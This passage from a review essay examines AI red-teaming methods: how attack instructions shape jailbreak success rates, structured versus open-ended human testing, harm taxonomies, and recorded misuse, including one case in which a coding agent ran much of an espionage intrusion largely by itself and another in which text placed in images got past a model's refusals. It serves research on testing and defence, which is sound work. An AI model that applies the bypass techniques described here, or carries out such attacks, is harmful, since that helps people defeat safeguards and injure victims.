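Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of instructions accounts for nearly as much variation in success as the choice of target model. In their main analysis, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of model multiplied them by 1.31. From a starting success rate of 17 per cent, the first change would raise the rate to about 20 per cent and the second to about 21 per cent.

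This comparison depends on which models the researchers tested. When they added the frontier model, which had much stronger defences, the figure for a typical change of model rose from 1.31 to about 5.7. Instructions matter nearly as much as the model only when the models are about equally easy to attack. Even among the original five models, the instructions, the kind of harm and the model together explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in whether attempts worked.

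Still, a red team usually can't choose its target, and rewriting instructions costs almost nothing. Even a small improvement from rewriting them may be worthwhile if the only alternative is to pay for more computing.

### High success without new harms

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes attack success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by the total, as a standard metric across the research literature. This rate can be high even when testers have discovered very little.

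Suppose one tester makes 100 attempts at the same well-known fraud and 40 of them work. Another tries 100 different ideas and five work, including two that aren't on any published list. The first tester has the higher success rate, but the second has found more that the developer didn't know about. Feffer and colleagues did not count how many different harms the attempts reached or compare them with a taxonomy, and they have no novelty ratings like those in the Nokia Bell Labs experiment.

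Success rates may not even measure success accurately. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which system is safer or which attack is better rest on comparisons between unlike things, or on measurements with low validity. Feffer and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using the same grader throughout, and they treat the success rate as only a rough guide.

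But the attempts changed with the instructions. In one example the researchers published, instructions about a specific copyright harm led the agent to request a short poem about a hacker, which would be of little use to anyone who wanted a protected work. If some instructions lead to milder requests, they may have a higher success rate without being any better at exposing danger. The success rate also gives equal weight to minor and severe harms.

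The published examples suggest that instructions influence what an agent tries. With the same target model, kind of harm and level of detail, the agent cast the model as a community moderator under one template and as a therapist under another. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so the examples can't show how often such differences occur.

It's also unclear how far the results apply to people. The main attacker was a small model with its reasoning switched off, because it refused to take part when it could reason. Human testers have professional knowledge and can ask what an instruction means. They can also get bored with a familiar harm and try something else. Feffer and colleagues say their simulations can't replace research with human participants, which they hope to encourage.

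### Assigning harms to human testers

An older exercise used human testers and tried to even out which harms they covered. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, start from the worry that people who choose their own targets will cluster around harms they already know or can easily produce. Their solution was to have a program assemble each tester's instructions from up to five parts:

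- a rule from the developer's safety policy that the tester should get the model to break
- how aggressive the attack should be
- a use for the model, such as entertainment or finding information
- a topic, which the tester chose
- for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target

In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with an unnamed language model under these instructions. The instructions left some room for invention because they let testers choose their own topic and approach.

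The main advantage of the structured exercise was that researchers could study combinations of race and gender. They found no significant difference between races or between genders in how often the model produced hate speech or stereotypes about them. But it did so more often for some combinations, including some groups of non-white women. In an open-ended exercise, testers might not have enough conversations about each combination for anyone to notice. A structured exercise can therefore reveal something new about a harm already on the list.

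Covering every combination requires many more conversations as the list grows. Four ethnic labels and three gender labels make 12 combinations, so 100 conversations about each would mean 1,200. Adding five age groups would raise that to 6,000. The testers also have to keep all the instructions in mind, which is one reason the researchers stopped at five parts.

Weidinger and colleagues also conclude that open-ended instructions don't give broader coverage than structured ones. They compared their conversations with those from two earlier exercises that they describe as more open-ended, one by Anthropic and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. They used a computer to group a sample from each exercise, along with real conversations that users had flagged as unsatisfactory, into 20 clusters by topic.

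The counts don't clearly show that the structured exercise was broader. By a simple calculation, its three largest clusters contained 56 per cent of its conversations, compared with 52 per cent for Anthropic and 43 per cent for DEF CON. The DEF CON conversations were the most spread out, partly because they included a lot of mathematics. The exercises also differed in their models, participants and aims. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that comparing existing datasets is no substitute for a controlled experiment.

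The contrast is much sharper for deliberate misuse. The two clusters about crime and requests for help with malicious acts contain 36 per cent of the Anthropic conversations but only 4 per cent of those from the structured exercise. The exercise's instructions led mainly to conversations about gender, race and medicine, and its testers followed them fairly evenly. A developer who saw only the exercise's results would have learned little about how criminals might use the model.

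Open-ended testing has gaps too. About 13 per cent of the conversations that real users had flagged fell into a cluster about image analysis or software. That cluster included no conversations from the structured exercise, one from Anthropic and 11 from DEF CON. Weidinger and colleagues mention that their testers couldn't upload documents, which real users sometimes can. A better list or a more imaginative tester wouldn't reveal harms that the test setup makes impossible.

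### How Microsoft looks for unlisted harms

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft advise red teams to start with what a system can do and where people will use it, rather than with a fixed list. The next step is to imagine the harm that could result and work back to how someone might cause it. The same language model might help one customer write fiction and another summarise patient records. Summarising patient records carries much more risk, and a general checklist for the model might not include it.

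Their cases also show that a new attack isn't necessarily a new harm. One model that accepts both text and images usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the words appeared in an image. This weakness was important, but almost any checklist would include the harm itself. The automated telephone scam was a more unusual idea, although fraud is also a standard category. A red team that reports "novel findings" should therefore explain whether it has found a new kind of harm, a new way for a criminal to use the system, or just a new way past its defences.

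Some of this exploration leads to a list of things to test. The Microsoft team is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. The guidelines will describe scenarios, give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and set out the possible harm to the user. Bullwinkel and colleagues also suggest turning red-team findings into new benchmarks, so that testers can check the next model for harms first found by exploring.

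By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many new categories of harm these operations found or how many hours each took, so their cases can't show how often skilled people find harms that benchmarks don't cover.

### When defenders know what testers will try

Defenders as well as testers can learn from a published list what to expect, but there is little evidence that defenders act on it. *Organization Matters* draws on 17 interviews with people working in or near red teaming in China, but on this point it relies mainly on one interviewee, a risk management expert who helped test a government chatbot. A manager had told the testers to use their imaginations because engineers would already have fixed any attack that worked and was documented online. The manager was assuming this, and nobody reports checking whether the fixes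 existed. The manager was also talking about methods of attack, whereas a taxonomy lists kinds of harm. An engineer who knows that testers will look for fraud still doesn't know how they will try to produce it.

If defenders do prepare for the test, they may fix the underlying problem or just block what they expect testers to type. The same expert described working from a government list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and writing prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. A chatbot with a simple filter could pass that test and still give harmful answers using other words.

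Lists can also narrow what people discuss. At a social media company, four testers divided a list of keywords among themselves, and one said that their discussions didn't go beyond the assigned words. An engineer at an e-commerce company said that it aimed to be only the "second least" compliant in its industry, to avoid attention from regulators. That company would probably choose the shortest list that wouldn't draw their attention, and it would have little reason to pay for a creative search.

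Yet the interviewers worry that pressure for novelty discourages careful work on known weaknesses. A published attack may still work because the fix was incomplete or a later update undid it, and a tester told to avoid old methods won't find out. The interviewers recommend using taxonomies to compare strategies and find gaps, but not as a script.

### The case for checklists

Repeatability is probably the strongest argument for a checklist. If a model fails 12 tests in March and the developer fixes it, repeating those tests in April shows whether the fix worked. If the team instead tries new ideas in April and finds nothing, the model may be safer or the ideas may have been worse.

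Comparisons between models need the same consistency. Bullwinkel and colleagues are wary of relying on benchmarks, but they agree that a common set of tests makes it easy to compare models. Weidinger and colleagues similarly argue for generating instructions from shared parts, because teams that use similar instructions can compare their results more reliably. A customer choosing between two models, or a regulator setting a minimum standard, may find comparable results more useful than one team's most surprising discovery.

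Two teams that use the same list of harms could still get different success rates if only one gives its testers examples, so a shared list isn't enough to make results comparable. Feffer and colleagues therefore recommend that teams publish their instructions or, if that would be dangerous, describe them using the thirteen features from the review. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a low success rate means that the model is safe or that the instructions were ineffective.

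A checklist also makes omissions visible. If it has 50 entries and the testers covered 45, anyone can see which five they missed. A team with open-ended instructions may not realise that all its members avoided the same subject. However, 45 out of 50 measures coverage only of that list.

Strict instructions may also waste what experienced testers know. Weidinger and colleagues expect specialists to find it harder to use their expertise when a program tells them what to attack, and suggest that specialists treat the instructions as a source of ideas. A former fraud investigator might start from a harm category and think of a scheme that the people who wrote it never considered. The software security researchers compared a checklist with creative methods using human teams, but nobody appears to have run a similar trial with people red teaming a general-purpose AI model, so it is still unknown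 whether these specialists would find more with a list or without one.

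## Checking imagined misuse against taxonomies and recorded cases

Whether testers work from a list or from their own ideas, someone has to decide whether an unusual idea is a new misuse pathway. This requires comparing the idea with the harms in existing hazard taxonomies, and judging whether people could carry it out with a real AI system and whether anyone would. An idea can pass either of these checks and fail the other.

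### How researchers compile taxonomies

In *LLM Harms*, Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025) built a taxonomy of language model harms from published research. They searched nine databases for work from January 2021 to June 2025 and narrowed 1,986 records to 200. They sorted the harms into five groups. The misuse group has three branches: creating harmful content, deceptive practices, and attacks on security and privacy. "Fraud and scam assistance" appears under deceptive practices.

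Chen and colleagues' search method was unlikely to turn up unfamiliar harms, because researchers can use it only to look for harms that already have a name. The team combined terms such as "large language model" with phrases for particular harms, such as "misinformation" or "hate speech generation". They stopped reading the results once two pages in a row had no new relevant titles.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) reviews existing taxonomies instead of individual studies. The Nokia Bell Labs researchers used this MIT project's categories to sort their teams' risks. The original review, which included a database search in April 2024, found 43 documents, and experts' later suggestions brought the total to 74. Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from these documents. They classified each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the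 cause is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. They also sorted the risks by type of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Three subdomains concern malicious use: disinformation and surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, and fraud and manipulation.

The reviewed frameworks covered only eight of the 24 subdomains on average. An idea's absence from one taxonomy is therefore weak evidence that it is new, because several others may include it.

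Before a new misuse pathway appears in the repository, someone has to notice it and write about it, someone else has to include it in a general framework, and the MIT team has to find that framework. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about only one kind of risk or one sector, so a paper on a single new fraud wouldn't qualify. This exclusion makes sense for a review of general frameworks, but it adds to the delay. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the December 2025 version added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories, so an idea missing from the repository in November could have been in it a month later.

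The literature also reflects what researchers choose to study. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) checked its categories against 133 recorded incidents. Unreliable outputs and bias were the most common failures, but academic work often focuses too much on adversarial attacks. The taxonomy's misuse category has seven entries, including deepfakes and disinformation, but none is called fraud. A romance scam that fits Chen and colleagues' taxonomy might therefore seem new under this one, unless a rater classified it as "bot abuse".

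In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the delay by building a taxonomy from Reddit posts. A language model picked out about 575,000 posts on AI harms from 5.7 million written between January 2025 and June 2026. It then grouped them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories without seeing any existing taxonomy. Two researchers compared the result with MIT's 24 subdomains and judged that it fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three. The Reddit taxonomy also had entries that MIT's lacked, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion.

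This is a faster way to find harms that users notice, but it is less suited to misuse. A fraud victim may never learn that AI was involved, and criminals have little reason to describe their methods on Reddit. The procedure also drops rare subjects. The model built the final categories from the 20,000 most common of about 43,000 concepts, and Rowe and colleagues found posts on some of the subjects their taxonomy lacked, but too few to form a category. The procedure would probably also drop a misuse pathway that only a handful of people had encountered.

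It is also hard to decide whether something fits a category. Two researchers who checked the model's labels for 60 posts agreed with each other on only 72 per cent of them, so a single rater's judgement that an idea is "not in the taxonomy" isn't very reliable. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders can consistently classify new risks with the MIT categories.

### Old as fraud, new as a practice

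In February 2026 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT for scams and other misuse. Some had posed as a dating agency, law firms or US officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). These schemes plainly count as fraud in the MIT taxonomy, which mentions impersonating someone for money in its description of that subdomain. But neither MIT's subdomains nor Chen and colleagues' categories include a fake dating agency that uses a chatbot, so the scheme is new at that level of detail.

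Almost any scheme is new at some level of detail, so novelty matters only if it changes what a developer or potential victim would need to do. A fake dating agency and a fake matchmaking service might need the same defences, but a fake law firm might need different ones, because its victims could check a register of lawyers.

Gaps seem to appear mainly at the finer levels of a taxonomy. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) sorted 1,331 AI incidents involving children, starting from broad categories in earlier taxonomies for adults. Those categories mostly fit, but the researchers had to add specific types of harm, such as sexual exploitation and compulsive use. Someone who had checked only the broad categories would have concluded that little was missing.

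An espionage campaign shows the same pattern for deliberate misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a suspected state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The agent carried out many stages of the attacks with little human involvement. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared the campaign with ATT&CK, MITRE's database of attackers' techniques.

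| Level of detail | How the campaign appears | Already listed? |
|---|---|---|
| MIT domain | Malicious actors and misuse | Yes |
| MIT subdomain | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Yes |
| ATT&CK techniques | 30 separate techniques | Yes |
| How the group combined the techniques | An AI agent runs many stages of the attack by itself | Not in ATT&CK |

The number of techniques was not unusual either, since dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk had used about as many. A red team that compared the campaign with ATT&CK one technique at a time would have found nothing new and missed the feature that most concerned Anthropic.

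Despite the gap in ATT&CK, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) had already discussed how to test whether an AI system could carry out cyberattacks autonomously, in *The PPOu Framework*. Checking whether an idea is new therefore requires searching the wider literature as well as the taxonomies.

### From possible to observed

Goldstein, at Georgetown University, and Sastry, at OpenAI, developed a framework for judging how likely people are to use a given AI system for a given harm. The framework, called PPOu, has three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. Assessors first check whether the system can do the harmful task even once, then how well it does the task compared with other methods, and finally whether people actually use it for that task.

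The framework starts after someone has chosen a misuse to assess. Goldstein and Sastry call this choice "Stage 0" and suggest sources of ideas for it, including experts, past incidents and taxonomies. They don't review methods for generating ideas, though they acknowledge that "risk assessment is constrained by threat ideation". Creative methods would help red teams at this stage, if they help at all.

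Red teaming is the usual way to test whether an imagined misuse is plausible. A successful attempt shows that it is, but a failed one doesn't rule it out, because a better prompt or extra software might have produced a different result. In the espionage campaign, the attackers demonstrated plausibility with software they had built around the model, which let it use hacking tools and link the stages of an attack. A red team that had tested the model only in a chat window could easily have concluded that it was incapable of such an attack.

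Performance is harder to judge. One method is a field experiment. To test whether someone could use AI to fake public opinion, Kreps and Kriner sent letters written by people and by a language model to 7,132 US state legislators. The legislators answered the AI's letters only slightly less often, so a fake campaign could plausibly work. Performance also depends on the alternatives, since a system adds little risk by giving dangerous instructions that anyone can find with an ordinary search engine.

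By that standard, the campaign's performance remains uncertain. The attackers got into some of their targets, but a skilled human team with existing tools might have done so too. To measure what the AI added, researchers would need to compare its success rate, speed and cost with such a team's, probably on mock networks. Guru and colleagues report no such comparison. They gave the group the maximum score of 100 on their own risk scale, which combines the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. They say these scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed, so the score can't replace a performance test.

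Evidence of observed use is much stronger. Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking what people used the system for, who they were and how often they did it. Here the purpose was espionage and the suspected user was a state-sponsored group. The frequency changed quickly. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals.

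The stages needn't happen in order, as Goldstein and Sastry accept. In this case the attackers provided evidence of plausibility and observed use at the same time, but performance is still an open question.

### Applying past incidents to new products

Past incidents can also suggest what to test in a new system. *RiskLens* describes a tool that takes a user's description of an AI product and recommends recorded incidents that might hold lessons for it. The tool draws on a collection of 10,443 products and 2,034 incidents of all kinds, including accidents. A language model then writes scenarios of how something similar could happen with the user's product.

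To rank the incidents, the tool compares each one with the product on eight features, such as the type of technology, the industry and the intended users. Each match adds a fixed amount to a total, similarity between the two descriptions also adds to it, and a formula converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The ranking model learned how much each feature should count. A shared type of technology counts most and would raise a score of 0.50 to about 0.76, while a shared way of interacting with users, such as voice, would raise it to about 0.62.

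The researchers compared RiskLens's recommendations with those of a simpler program that used only the similarity between descriptions. For an email marketing product, the simpler program chose an incident in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge. RiskLens chose a more relevant incident, in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails.

| Comparison with the simpler program | RiskLens preferred |
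|---|---|
| Original version | 212 of 246 pairs (86.2%) |
| Original version, on products from the following 20 months | 128 of 150 pairs (85.3%) |
| Version with 13 more features, under revised criteria | 224 of 245 pairs (91.4%) |

These win rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because GPT-4o judged the comparisons and also supplied the relevance ratings used to train the ranking model. The tool may have won partly by learning GPT-4o's preferences. GPT-4o's choices matched one researcher's on 86 per cent of 50 pairs, which gives some reassurance, but a second researcher only verified those human judgements, and no outside experts took part. The rise to 91.4 per cent is also hard to interpret because the researchers changed the judging criteria as well as the tool.

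In a separate study, 21 people with experience of AI drew up a plan for assessing a product's risks, used RiskLens, and then revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the questionnaire, including novelty. Nobody else rated the plans. The study also had no control group, so people might have given similar ratings after spending the same time reading news stories about AI failures.

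RiskLens can show a team that a known harm might affect its product, which is useful if the team hadn't thought of it. But the tool can recommend only recorded incidents. The scenarios it generates could go beyond those incidents, though the researchers didn't test whether any were missing from existing taxonomies.

The tool's features also show how fixed categories can hide change. The share of products classed as autonomous agents rose from 1 to 18 per cent between the earlier and later collections. GPT-4o still assigned every later product a category on all eight features, but its instructions required it to choose one of the permitted values each time, however badly they fitted. The researchers accept that a complete set of labels doesn't show that the categories are adequate.

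### New kinds of misuse, or familiar ones done faster

AI developers publish reports on the accounts they ban, and most of the misuse in them is familiar. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes an organised scam network that used AI to do its existing work faster and with fewer errors. Of the eight case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), three concern scams and four covert influence operations. The accompanying announcement, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), notes that people typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* also describes the tactics as long-standing.

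Some recorded cases are new only in their subject. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of accounts, probably from China, that tried to influence American arguments about AI. Governments have long run covert propaganda campaigns, but until recently they had little reason to run one about AI.

Anthropic's more detailed figures come from Guru and colleagues' analysis of 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. All 13,873 actions that the researchers recorded fitted an existing ATT&CK category, and the most common techniques changed little over the year. About 69 per cent of the accounts used AI to develop attack tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5 per cent used it to move through a network they had already entered.

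That perfect fit is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers identified techniques in summaries of each account's activity and matched them to ATT&CK, so a new combination of familiar techniques would still produce a list of familiar techniques, as the espionage campaign did.

The greater change may be in who can cause a familiar harm. Anthropic reports that lone criminals and a political activist attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. A taxonomy of harms doesn't capture this change, because the harm is the same whoever causes it. But a potential victim faces a different risk when one person can attempt an attack that once required a government's resources.

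The attacks may also have become more serious. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the first and second halves of their study, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the percentages may not apply to all the accounts Anthropic banned.

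On this evidence, most observed misuse is familiar harm done faster, on a larger scale or by less skilled people. The clearest exception is the degree to which AI agents now run attacks themselves, a new method that still results in theft and espionage. This conclusion covers only what two companies found on their own services and chose to publish. Others may misuse models they run on their own computers, where no developer can monitor them.

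### What recorded cases cannot rule out

Someone who warns of an unusual kind of misuse can reply that these reports include only the misuse that developers detected, so they give a distorted picture if undetected cases differ from detected ones. Suppose criminals try 90 familiar schemes and 10 new ones, and a developer detects half of the familiar schemes but only a tenth of the new ones. The developer would record 45 familiar schemes and one new one. New schemes would make up about 2 per cent of the recorded cases, although they were 10 per cent of the schemes tried.

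Collecting more cases with the same systems wouldn't correct the error, because those systems would keep missing the same schemes. Recorded cases can also make misuse look more inventive than it usually is. The cases in Anthropic's September report probably do, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones it had found.

Even a complete record would cover only the past. Goldstein and Sastry point out that people may take up a tool they previously ignored, and that a newer system may succeed where an older one failed. In its September report, Anthropic found no misuse of its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, apart from one case of illicitly copying a model's abilities. The models' safeguards may explain this, but the finding gives little idea of what criminals could do with a similarly powerful model that had weaker safeguards.

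Recorded cases can't refute a warning about a misuse that hasn't happened yet. This is equally true of foolish and sensible warnings, so it gives no reason to believe either. The person giving the warning still needs other evidence, such as a test showing that a current system can do the task and does it better than the alternatives. Researchers can often run such tests before anyone is harmed.

The absence of recorded cases can still be evidence against some warnings. If a fraud would be cheap, profitable and obvious to its victims, and suitable AI systems have been available for two years, the lack of reports is a reason to doubt that it works or appeals to criminals. Two years without a case is much weaker evidence against a warning about a rare disaster, because an event with a 5 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 90 per cent chance of not happening in two years.

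Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking groups of experts to forecast which misuses future systems will make possible. They warn that such forecasts have a mixed record, citing a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers, most of which had a success rate below 50 per cent.
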